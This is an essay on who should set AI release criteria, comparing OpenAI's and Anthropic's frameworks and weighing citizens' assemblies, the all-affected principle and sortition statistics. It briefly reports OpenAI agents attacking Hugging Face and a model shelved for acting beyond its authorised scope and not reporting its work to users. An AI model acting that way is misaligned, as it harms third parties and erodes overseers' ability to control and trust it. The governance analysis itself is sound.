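# Lay deliberation and the legitimacy of AI release criteria

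## What are release criteria, and who sets them today?

Release criteria are the conditions that an AI system must meet before its developer deploys it. Companies that develop advanced AI models set these criteria themselves, deciding when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published theirs in a document that lists the dangers they test for and the precautions they take when a model proves capable of causing them. Specialists write the criteria and executives apply them, but a mistake could harm many people who have never used the product. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want to bring in lay deliberation, structured discussion in which people without special expertise hear evidence, weigh reasons and reach a judgment. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose the members by lottery.

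Whether lay deliberation could help to justify a release criterion depends on which decisions the criterion involves. A criterion has four parts. The harm is what the criterion guards against. The measurement is the test, or other evidence, of how close a system comes to causing that harm. The threshold is the measured level at which the developer may no longer release the system, or may release it only with safeguards. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the system has not crossed the threshold, and who has to show it. A limit on lead in tap water has the same four parts: illness in children, a laboratory analysis, a maximum concentration in micrograms per litre, and a rule about how many samples have to pass.

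### OpenAI's cybersecurity criterion, part by part

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The cybersecurity criterion is a good one to examine because OpenAI has since had to use it.

OpenAI counts only "severe harm", which it defines in a footnote as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It used to track persuasion (a model's ability to change people's minds, for instance about politics) but removed it from the framework in 2025 because such risks did not fit the definition. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if someone can construct a test for it, so its choice of harms depends partly on what can currently be measured.

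The threshold has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole cyber operation against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In the 2025 text, it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

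OpenAI's staff decide in advance which test scores will stand for "reasonably hardened" and "many", and call these scores "indicative thresholds". They then run automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses requests, using the best supporting software available. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the automated results leave doubt, staff can order a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to draw out the dangerous ability.

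The standard of proof is the loosest of the four. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, can recommend deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no probability for either term. The evidence required also depends on the test results. If the scores stay below the indicative levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and ask for nothing more. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff must write a report on each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it and the remaining risk. OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

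### Who fixes each part

OpenAI sets all four parts of its criteria itself. Its Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how harm could arise and recommends what to do about a given model. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders take part as experts, who may test models and safeguards or give the group an opinion if it asks for one. The public receives disclosures, which OpenAI may redact.

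Anthropic's criteria are structured differently, though the same kind of people decide. The company rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the term, and lists existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. Some thresholds are fairly exact. One threshold for automated research is met when Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The standard of proof is a "strong argument" that the catastrophe in question has not become significantly more likely.

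Since version 3.0, however, that standard has been part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it cannot promise to follow these alone, because the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued. It does promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must also approve the report. Anthropic chooses outside reviewers for their expertise and independence, with the trust's approval.

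This leaves much to the judgment of the people in charge, as Anthropic's own account shows. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company also thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether each leading developer's safety arguments are adequate.

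Legislators and regulators have begun to set parts of the release criteria. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to write their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria". These consist of measurable tiers of risk, usually defined by what a model can do, and a justified rule for deciding when the risk is acceptable. The code also names some harms that every signatory must consider, including harmful manipulation, which is close to the field that OpenAI dropped. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further and quantifies the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Both figures are far lower than OpenAI's,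 which are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. But the law leaves it to large developers to write and publish their own thresholds and to describe how they use outside assessors.

Requiring audits would not by itself change who sets the criteria, because an auditor normally checks whether a company followed its own written rules. Anthropic already commissions such a review about once a year and limits it to procedural compliance. The public has little part in any of these arrangements. Voters elect the legislators who defined the harm in California, organised groups could comment on drafts of the European code, and everyone else can read what the companies publish.

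### Two decisions in September 2026

OpenAI applied its standards to two models within a month and released only one. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, but limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of approved users. News came on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October.

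OpenAI had defined the harm and the threshold before it found that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the line. The standard of proof was still unsettled, and OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were good enough while it was changing its rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the Critical level. The breach was a July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rewriting was no surprise, but the company was revising its own criterion while it had a product waiting.

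GPT-6.1 Astra failed on criteria for which none of the three tracked fields has a threshold. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The framework lists "instruction alignment" among the claims OpenAI can make about a model's safety, but it sets no pass mark, and an outsider cannot tell how far below the bar the model fell. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the danger of unauthorised action. Tests can show how often a model oversteps, but how much overstepping to tolerate in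 return for a more diligent assistant is a judgement, which OpenAI's staff made cautiously in this case.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it also rated Critical. On 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and Astra is the company's first public model to rate High in AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use both models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) adds that OpenAI tightened the cyber safeguards so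 much that they may hinder some legitimate security research.

In about eighteen months, OpenAI went from saying it would halt development at the "Critical" level until it had specified safeguards to selling models at that level to subscribers, with filters and monitoring. This need not be a breach, since the halt was only meant to last until the safeguards existed. But it shows that naming a threshold settles little if the same company decides what happens when a model crosses it.

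OpenAI has also tightened its own requirements. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after that launch, describes safety reviews before a model may pass from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also introduces "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee are still the reviewers. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's leaders published on 30 November, proposes shared capability thresholds for the industry. It treats how far AI should surpass human intelligence as a question for society, but names no procedure by which society might answer it.

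### Ways of asking the public

Practitioners of public participation can offer several procedures, of which the citizens' assembly is the most demanding. The undated *Draft citizens’ assembly standards for comment* sets out what organisers must do to call a process a citizens' assembly.

A lay deliberation begins with a question that has more than one possible answer and involves trade-offs. The body that will make the decision says at the start what the members can change, and publicly commits to a detailed response. The organisers then draw a random pool of people and select from it at least 40 whose demographic mix matches the population (selection by lottery is called sortition). They pay expenses and a gift of at least £50 a day, so that members who could not otherwise afford to attend can come.

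The members meet for at least 30 hours over four or more days. In the learning phase they hear and question witnesses with differing views, while an independent advisory group checks the agenda for balance. They then hold discussions in small groups, with at most nine people per facilitator, and change groups to hear from as many other members as possible. Finally they settle on recommendations, often by vote. The organisers publish the conclusions and the reasons for them, ideally with a minority report if some members dissent, and the decision-makers respond publicly. A citizens' jury works in much the same way with fewer people. Both are kinds of mini-public, a small group of citizens selected to mirror a population and asked to deliberate.

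Other methods ask less of people and produce something different.

| Method | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 40 or more people, chosen by lottery | Hear witnesses and deliberate for days | Joint recommendations with reasons |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred | Fill in a questionnaire, hear experts and discuss, then fill it in again | Individual opinions before and after |
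| Opinion poll | A sample, often about a thousand | Answer fixed questions once, unprepared | Percentages |
| Wiki-survey | Whoever the organisers invite online | Choose between pairs of statements and add their own | A ranking |

A deliberative poll has a learning phase much like an assembly's, but its participants never have to agree on anything. It estimates what the public would think if it knew more. An opinion poll records what people think now, and on a subject like zero-day exploits many will be thinking about it for the first time. A wiki-survey gives each statement a priority score based on how often participants choose it over another statement. A 2023 ranking of AI risks for OpenAI used this method. Participants can raise concerns the organisers missed, which a fixed questionnaire does not allow, but they give no reasons and need not consider what they would give up by putting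 one thing above another.

A company can learn from a ranking which harms people care about most, but not how sure it should be that a model is safe before releasing it, because nobody has asked the participants to weigh delay against danger. An assembly could consider that question if a developer asked it to, though it is unclear whether some forty people chosen by lot can speak for everybody else.

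### Legitimacy, acceptance and correctness

People who call for public input often say that it would make decisions about AI more legitimate. Legitimacy can mean a decision-maker's right to decide for others, or it can mean that people accept the decision-maker or the decision as rightful, which is called perceived legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word in the second, sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully.

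Acceptance and the right to decide do not always go together. A company might win acceptance with good products and good publicity but have no better claim to decide than before. A public authority might have every right to decide and still be widely distrusted. Surveys can measure acceptance, but showing that someone has the right to decide takes an argument.

Abiri's main point still applies, even though his vocabulary is different. He argues that good performance does not establish anyone's right to set the rules, and his evidence is social media. The platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should govern what everyone sees. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews content decisions much as a court would. Abiri thinks such a body can make decisions fairer without justifying the company's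 power to make them. The same is true of an advisory group inside an AI company, however careful its members are.

Whether a release criterion is correct is a separate question from whether those who set it were entitled to do so or followed the rules. If GPT-6.2 Astra never helps anyone do serious damage, OpenAI will have been right that its safeguards were good enough, but one could still ask what entitled it to take that risk on other people's behalf. A citizens' assembly with a clear public mandate could follow every rule in the draft standards and still recommend a threshold that turns out to be far too high.

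## Why should people affected by an AI system have a say in its release?

The most direct argument for giving the public a say in release starts from risk:

1. Releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, imposes risks on people who never agreed to bear them.
2. People whose interests a decision affects have a claim to a say in it.
3. Therefore the people who bear the risks of a release have a claim to a say in that release.

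The conclusion follows only if exposing people to a risk affects their interests even when nothing goes wrong. This seems right for serious risks. Someone whose neighbour keeps explosives in the garage has a complaint before anything explodes. She can make it without knowing any chemistry, and a chemist who lives across town doesn't share it just because he understands explosives better. Expertise appears in neither premise. Specialists may have to establish how dangerous a model is, which bears on whether premise 1 is true, but people have a claim to a say because of what they could lose.

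The argument that people should have a say because a system affects them differs from the argument that consulting the public leads to better decisions. *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* (2023) combines the two, arguing that a small group of developers cannot foresee the risks of a technology that a whole society uses, and that their choice of values gives the technology no democratic legitimacy. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, separate them. If participation matters only for its results, the case for it fails once someone finds a procedure with better results. The argument from being affected would still hold, but it gives no reason to expect that the public will choose well.

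*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists the safety thresholds a model must meet before release among the choices that a public might make democratically, but it takes no position on which of these choices the public should make.

### Versions of the principle

Premise 2 is the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must have the approval of all. Many credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

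Dahl thought that including everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also raised problems with it. Neighbours affected in the same way by school policy may have different stakes in zoning, so each decision might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend had also suggested to him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in American elections because of how those elections affected them.

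Dahl was writing about governments, and an AI developer is not one. But Fung and Gray report that most contributors to the volume they introduce extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) applies it to every individual and community that AI systems affect.

Robert Goodin drew the widest conclusion. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), he argued that everyone whom a decision might possibly affect should have a vote on it, through representatives. For many decisions, that means everyone in the world. He reasoned that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends in turn on who decides. Suppose a company shelves a model that would have put a thousand translators out of work. It would be odd to say that the translators had no stake in the decision just because it left them where they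 were.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argued that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a release would benefit three people by one unit each and harm a fourth by six units. With one vote each, the release passes by three to one, although it does more harm than good. If votes are instead weighted by each person's share of the total stakes, the fourth person has six ninths of the vote and the release fails. If people vote for whatever benefits them, this weighting always selects the option with the greater total benefit. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a strict form of the idea, in which a person's weight depends only on how much the decision at hand affects her interests, regardless of her weight in other decisions.

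The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which holds that only people under an authority have a right to vote on what it does. Locke and Rousseau justified citizens' political rights by pointing to the government's power to command them. David Miller also denies that being affected is enough. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), he emphasizes solidarity, arguing that people who vote together need enough in common to trust and listen to each other.

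The choice between these principles matters for AI. A company that sells a chatbot has authority only over its own employees, so under the all-subjected principle the public has no right to a vote on the release. Californians have a right to a vote, through their legislators, on the laws that govern the release, but a Mexican whom the same model endangers does not. This changes if a state uses the model to govern, for instance by having it check welfare claims, because the claimants are then subject to an authority that acts through the model.

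### Who counts for a frontier model?

Users are the easiest to identify, but premise 1 fits them least well, because they chose the product and can usually stop using it. Some users have less choice, though. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that many people can hardly avoid search engines and social media, and an employee whose manager tells her to work with an AI model is in a similar position.

Non-users have a clearer complaint. *Bridging Deliberative Democracy* gives the example of school teachers, who have to deal with their students' use of ChatGPT even if they never use it themselves. The harms that OpenAI's cybersecurity criterion guards against would also fall mostly on non-users, such as patients in a hospital whose computers an attacker has disabled. When OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to the risk, and no OpenAI customer had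 launched the attack. Premise 1 therefore applies to developers' internal use of their models as well as to release.

Fung and Gray summarise Thomas Christiano's argument that people's bargaining power should match what they have at stake. He observes that in the labour market, people with more at stake tend to have less power. Someone who needs a restaurant job to pay the rent has far more at stake than the owner, who can hire somebody else. A translator whose clients are trying out a new model is in a similar position. The developer's own employees have an additional claim under the all-subjected principle because they take its orders, but they may also hold shares that rise in value if the release goes ahead.

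People in other countries share the risks of AI systems released by the leading American developers but have no vote in the United States. A case from philanthropy suggests that a developer's good intentions do not remove their complaint. In a chapter summarised by Fung and Gray, Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss some $100 million that the Gates Foundation spent on AIDS treatment in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality grew and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics say the foundation's high pay drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The people affected had little opportunity to influence the programme. An AI company that expects its model to benefit humanity is making a similar judgement for many more people.

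Future people have an interest in whether humanity survives, and Anthropic's policy lists existential threats among the risks it addresses. But future people can't vote, or object to anyone who claims to represent them, so people living now will have to do whatever the principle requires on their behalf.

Not everyone in these groups would want more caution. Patients may be waiting for a treatment that a better model would help find, and security researchers may want fewer restrictions. Withholding a model affects people too, so members of the public who had a say might sometimes ask for a faster release.

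### Objections and replies

Goodin's version of the principle gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, which many critics see as a reason to reject it. For the largest AI risks, though, nearly everyone may be the right group to include. An attack on critical infrastructure or an engineered pandemic would also harm people outside the developer's country. The number of people is a practical problem only if each of them has to vote. They could instead have representatives, perhaps drawn by lot, or take part in hearings, or the decision-maker could have a duty to examine how a decision will affect them.

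One could also shorten the list by counting only important interests, or only likely effects. Angell and Huseby note that any version of the principle must specify which interests count and whether people must be actually, probably or possibly affected. Proportional voting is harder still because it requires an estimate of each person's stake, which is roughly the size of the harm they might suffer multiplied by its probability. At present, most people who can estimate that probability for an unreleased model work for its developer. Applying the argument therefore requires expertise to work out who has how much at stake, even though the argument does not rely on expertise.

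Robert Nozick attacked the principle more directly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, four men propose to a woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The example also counts against weighting votes by how much each person has at stake, since a suitor may have more at stake in her answer than in most elections.

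The usual reply is that the woman has a right to decide about her own life and the rejected men lose only something they hoped for, whereas a patient who dies because attackers have shut down a hospital loses something that was hers. The reply works, but it means premise 2 is too broad. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the general point that arguments for global democracy leave it unclear what is wrong with being affected. A narrower premise avoids Nozick's example: people have a claim to a say in decisions that endanger what they have a right to, such as their lives, health and property. A rival company that loses customers to a new model then has no more claim than a rejected suitor. The translator is a hard case, because few people have a right to keep their trade but losing it can ruin them.

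If the argument relies this heavily on rights, however, respecting people's rights might be enough without giving them a say. Fung and Gray describe two versions of this criticism. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks that what is decided usually matters more than who decides it. Anna Stilz argues that having a say protects important interests poorly, because a minority such as the Navajo in the United States can have the vote and still be outvoted.

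This is a serious objection, but rights leave a lot undecided when the issue is risk. Nobody has a right to be free of all risk from other people, or driving would be impermissible. A right to life does not settle whether a one in ten thousand chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable in exchange for better software and faster medical research. Somebody has to choose an acceptable level of risk, and the people who will live with it have a reasonable claim to take part in the choice.

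A company's ownership of a model does not normally include the freedom to endanger other people by selling it to anyone who wants it. Even Nozick, who defended property rights about as strongly as any philosopher, devoted a chapter of the same book to when people may prohibit risky acts and what compensation they then owe. Selling a model widely may be democratic in one sense, but it does not give the public a say in the model's release. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, participation in its development and sharing of its profits from wider control over its governance, and points out that a public with control might choose to restrict access.

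On a better version of the property objection, the law may restrict dangerous products, but outsiders have no place in the company's own decisions. Stilz observes that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately govern themselves without being democracies. That seems right for most of an AI company's decisions, such as whom it hires or what its product looks like, but it is much less convincing for releasing a model that the company itself has rated capable of critical harm to others.

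People outside AI companies also contribute to the companies' models. *The Right to AI* argues that data is socially produced. In another chapter that Fung and Gray discuss, Laura Valentini thinks she deserved some influence over the Brexit referendum, although she was not a British citizen, because she had contributed to the country's cooperative arrangements. People whose writing went into a model could make a similar claim. But that claim would be based on contributing to the model rather than being affected by it, so it would cover different people. It would leave out, for example, a cyberattack victim who has never written anything online.

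### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks that this demand

- rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer to any real need for legitimation;
- is redundant, because it overlaps with governance that already exists;
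- uses up a lot of resources, which leads to injustice;
- is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own;
- is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

Wielinga and Buijsman report that Himmelreich gives three conditions under which something needs democratic legitimation, one of which is that it coerces people or has a pervasive impact on their lives. He denies that AI ever has such an impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already had the relevant power. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that social networks and search engines could not have their impact without their algorithms. This answer also applies to frontier developers, whose influence comes almost entirely from their models. No legislature or electorate gave them that influence. Himmelreich's argument is stronger for public bodies, since a welfare office that adopts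 an AI system already answers to an elected government. However, Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants introduced such systems on their own authority.

Public bodies mostly do not set release criteria at present. Under both the European code and California's law, developers write their own thresholds. If public bodies did set the criteria, the objection that giving affected people a say is redundant would be decisive.

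The objection about resources is harder to answer. Himmelreich points out that the most marginalized people lack the time, money and connections to take part, so a participatory process may serve those who have them. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, as the draft standards for citizens' assemblies also require. They accept that payment will not always be enough, since some people cannot take part at all and others will have to represent their needs.

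Participation can be short-sighted. A panel of Californians might well overlook a danger to people in Bangladesh, but so might a company's safety staff. In both cases the remedy is to set limits that the decision-maker may not cross. Himmelreich's last objection is stronger against some complaints than others. Consulting more people may do little to fix an AI system that discriminates against the poor, but giving people a say is the obvious response when the complaint is that a company is risking their lives without asking them.

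Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than leave AI to the companies. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly prefers indirect oversight, because direct participation could be expensive, slow and a burden on citizens. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, concede that democratization may have drawbacks but think that several common arguments against it rest on misconceptions. The argument that people should have a say in what affects them is compatible with Himmelreich's alternative, because a regulator that answers to elected politicians is one way of giving them a say. His objections are also strongest against participation in every decision about AI. Releasing a frontier model is a comparatively rare decision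 with very high stakes, so the expense of consulting people is easier to justify.

### Protection, hearing, consent and decision

"A say" can mean several things, and the argument owes some of its appeal to the vagueness. Four rights are worth separating.

| Right | What it requires of the developer | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| To protection | Keep the risk to them within acceptable limits | Everyone, including children and future people |
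| To a hearing | Let them speak, consider what they say and answer it | Anyone who can speak, or a representative |
| To consent | Do not go ahead unless each of them agrees | Anyone who can understand the risk |
| To decide | Abide by what they choose | Members of the body that votes |

The argument clearly supports protecting the people affected. Valentini denies that being affected settles who should decide, but still thinks decision-makers should take affected people's interests into account almost everywhere. Developers' own policies already aim to provide some protection. But a company could protect people without any contact with them, while deciding alone how much danger is acceptable for them.

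Two considerations support giving affected people a hearing. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think that philanthropists who do only good still disrespect their beneficiaries if they exclude them from decisions about their own lives. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. From this, Wielinga and Buijsman infer that developers must let affected people speak and give due weight to their views, even if doing so doesn't improve the outcome.

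Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups divided goods with the help of an algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change its allocation, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman take the result to show the value of having a voice, but they acknowledge that participants may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's allocation was already the best. The experiment measured only how fair people thought the procedure was.

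Affected people's say can continue after release, which matters for release criteria because some harms only become visible once people are using the model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends on citizens' ability to respond to what their government is doing and to withdraw their consent, and that the public should likewise be able to raise problems with a deployed system collectively. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes giving people outside a company who are affected by its products a stronger ability to contest its decisions.

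Requiring consent from everyone at risk would be too strict, because a single refusal anywhere in the world would block any release. The same rule would block most new drugs and power stations. Individual consent works badly even for much smaller matters. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people who click through privacy notices are neither informed nor in control. It also notes that one person's data often reveals things about others who were never asked. It proposes that an assembly of randomly selected people should consent to data processing on behalf of everyone concerned. This may be a good way to make the decision, but it is not consent in the ordinary sense. When I consent to surgery, I give up my own right not to be cut, and strangers cannot give it up for me. An assembly could still make the decision if it had the authority to do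 so.

The most difficult question is whether affected people have that authority. If "a say" in premise 2 means a vote, Nozick's example shows that the premise is false, and the narrower version in terms of rights still does not show that each person at risk must have a vote. If it means a hearing, the premise is plausible, but the company could listen and then do as it liked. Getting from a hearing to a right to decide requires two more claims. The first is that nobody may impose a serious risk on other people purely on their own authority. The second is that when individual consent is impossible and everyone has to live with the same decision, that decision belongs to a body accountable to the people at risk.

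Both steps are reasonable, and they resemble the usual case for having a state make laws about dangerous activities. They count against letting a company be the final judge of its own release criteria. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that Google and the European Union have both specified that AI should not reinforce biases, but that democratic legitimacy may still depend a great deal on which of them issues the rule. But a parliament, a regulator under its control or an assembly with a public mandate could each answer to the people at risk, and the argument from being affected does not favour one of these over the others.

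## Can a few dozen people drawn by lot speak for everyone affected?

People who are put at risk have a claim to a say, but a citizens' assembly has seats for very few of them. Everyone else needs a reason to regard the members as speaking for them. Drawing members by lot is meant to provide two reasons: everyone had the same chance of a seat, and the members resemble the population they come from.

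*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal lottery. If organisers pick k members at random from a population of n, each person's chance of a seat is k/n. A group that makes up 15% of the population will, on average, make up 15% of the panel. This holds even for groups that nobody thought to include, such as people who work nights.

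Every adult has an equal but tiny chance of being drawn. In a country with 50 million adults, the chance of a seat in an assembly of 100 is 1 in 500,000. Even if a new assembly of that size met every week for fifty years, only about one adult in 190 would ever serve. Nearly everyone therefore has to rely on the assembly's resemblance to the population.

The lottery also gives an equal chance only to people on the list from which organisers draw names. A lottery among Californians gives a Mexican no chance, even if the same AI model endangers both. Drawing fairly can be hard even within one country. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that a fair draw is straightforward where the state keeps a central population register, as the Nordic countries do. Elsewhere organisers may have to go through individual municipalities, and the paper looks for ways to contact as few of them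 as possible.

### From 10,000 letters to 100 members

Most people turn the invitation down. Practitioners told Flanigan and colleagues that 2 to 5% typically accept. British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform drew 1,715 volunteers from 23,034 letters, or about 7%.

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people to fill 100 seats and 4% accept. The 400 volunteers will not be typical, so organisers set quotas to correct for this. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans, 12 to 20 undecided voters and 30 to 36 people with a college degree. An algorithm then randomly picks a panel that meets all the quotas.

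Quotas for age and education do not correct for differences in willingness to attend. If half the population worries about AI, and worried people accept the invitation at a rate of 6% while the others accept at 2%, then 10,000 invitations will produce 400 volunteers, 300 of them worried. If worry is unrelated to age or education, a panel drawn from these volunteers to match the population on both will have about 75 worried members out of 100, even though only half the population is worried.

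Flanigan and colleagues propose choosing volunteers with a probability inversely proportional to how likely they were to volunteer. In the example, each worried volunteer would have a one in six chance of a seat, and each of the others a one in two chance. Everyone sent a letter then starts with the same 1% chance of a seat (6% of one sixth, or 2% of one half), and the panel is evenly split on average. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that reversing the skew of the pool makes it mathematically impossible to give all volunteers equal chances.

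It is hard to know how likely each person was to volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues estimate this by comparing the volunteers with a survey of the general population. The method works only for traits that both datasets record, so organisers who don't ask volunteers how worried they are about AI cannot correct for that worry.

Ordinary quotas may not make a panel representative in how worried its members are, because worry may not be tied closely enough to other traits. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this for concern about climate change. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew panels from it with a standard selection algorithm. Panels with demographic quotas reflected the pool's climate concern no better than panels drawn at random, and adding a quota for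 political party barely helped. A quota for climate concern itself helped a great deal.

So organisers of a panel on AI should probably ask volunteers what they think about AI and set quotas based on the answers. This would correct the imbalance in the example, but organisers would still have to choose which attitude to measure. Worry about jobs is different from worry about catastrophe, and a general taste for risk may matter more than either when the question is how safe is safe enough. A panel of 100 can meet only a limited number of quotas. Even among equally worried people, those who answer the letter may differ in other ways from those who don't.

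Organisers in other fields have sometimes selected members partly by their views. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a long-running British panel whose selection criteria included concern about climate change and political views. According to the paper, assemblies have not often selected members by political views, and this has led to political imbalance.

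An assembly can also become less representative after selection, as members drop out. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies, 22 Canadian and three American, and found that members were more likely to drop out if they were young, had little schooling, lacked settled housing, or were Indigenous or from a racial minority. Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but must choose them before knowing who will leave. The energy panel lost members during its work and recruited seven replacements through a market research method. The replacements got a one-day briefing on the discussions they had missed.

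### What a 60% vote means

Even if organisers solved all these problems and the panel were a random sample, its votes would still have sampling error. If 60% of a panel of n people vote for something, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

| Members | Margin of error on a 60% vote | Plausible support in the population | Chance that a group making up 1% of the population has no member |
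|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 45 to 75% | 67% |
| 100 | 10 points | 50 to 70% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 57 to 63% | Almost none |

"Support in the population" here means what people would think if they had gone through the same process, since the members have heard evidence that the public has not. With 40 members, the minimum in the draft standards for citizens' assemblies, a 60% vote is compatible with most people taking the opposite view. With 100 members, the same vote is just about enough to show a majority. If 90% of 40 members agree, however, the margin of error is about nine points, so the majority is not in doubt.

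The formula assumes that people vote independently, but assembly members have spent days persuading each other. One eloquent member can sway a whole discussion group, and a second panel drawn in the same way might have had someone equally eloquent on the other side. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

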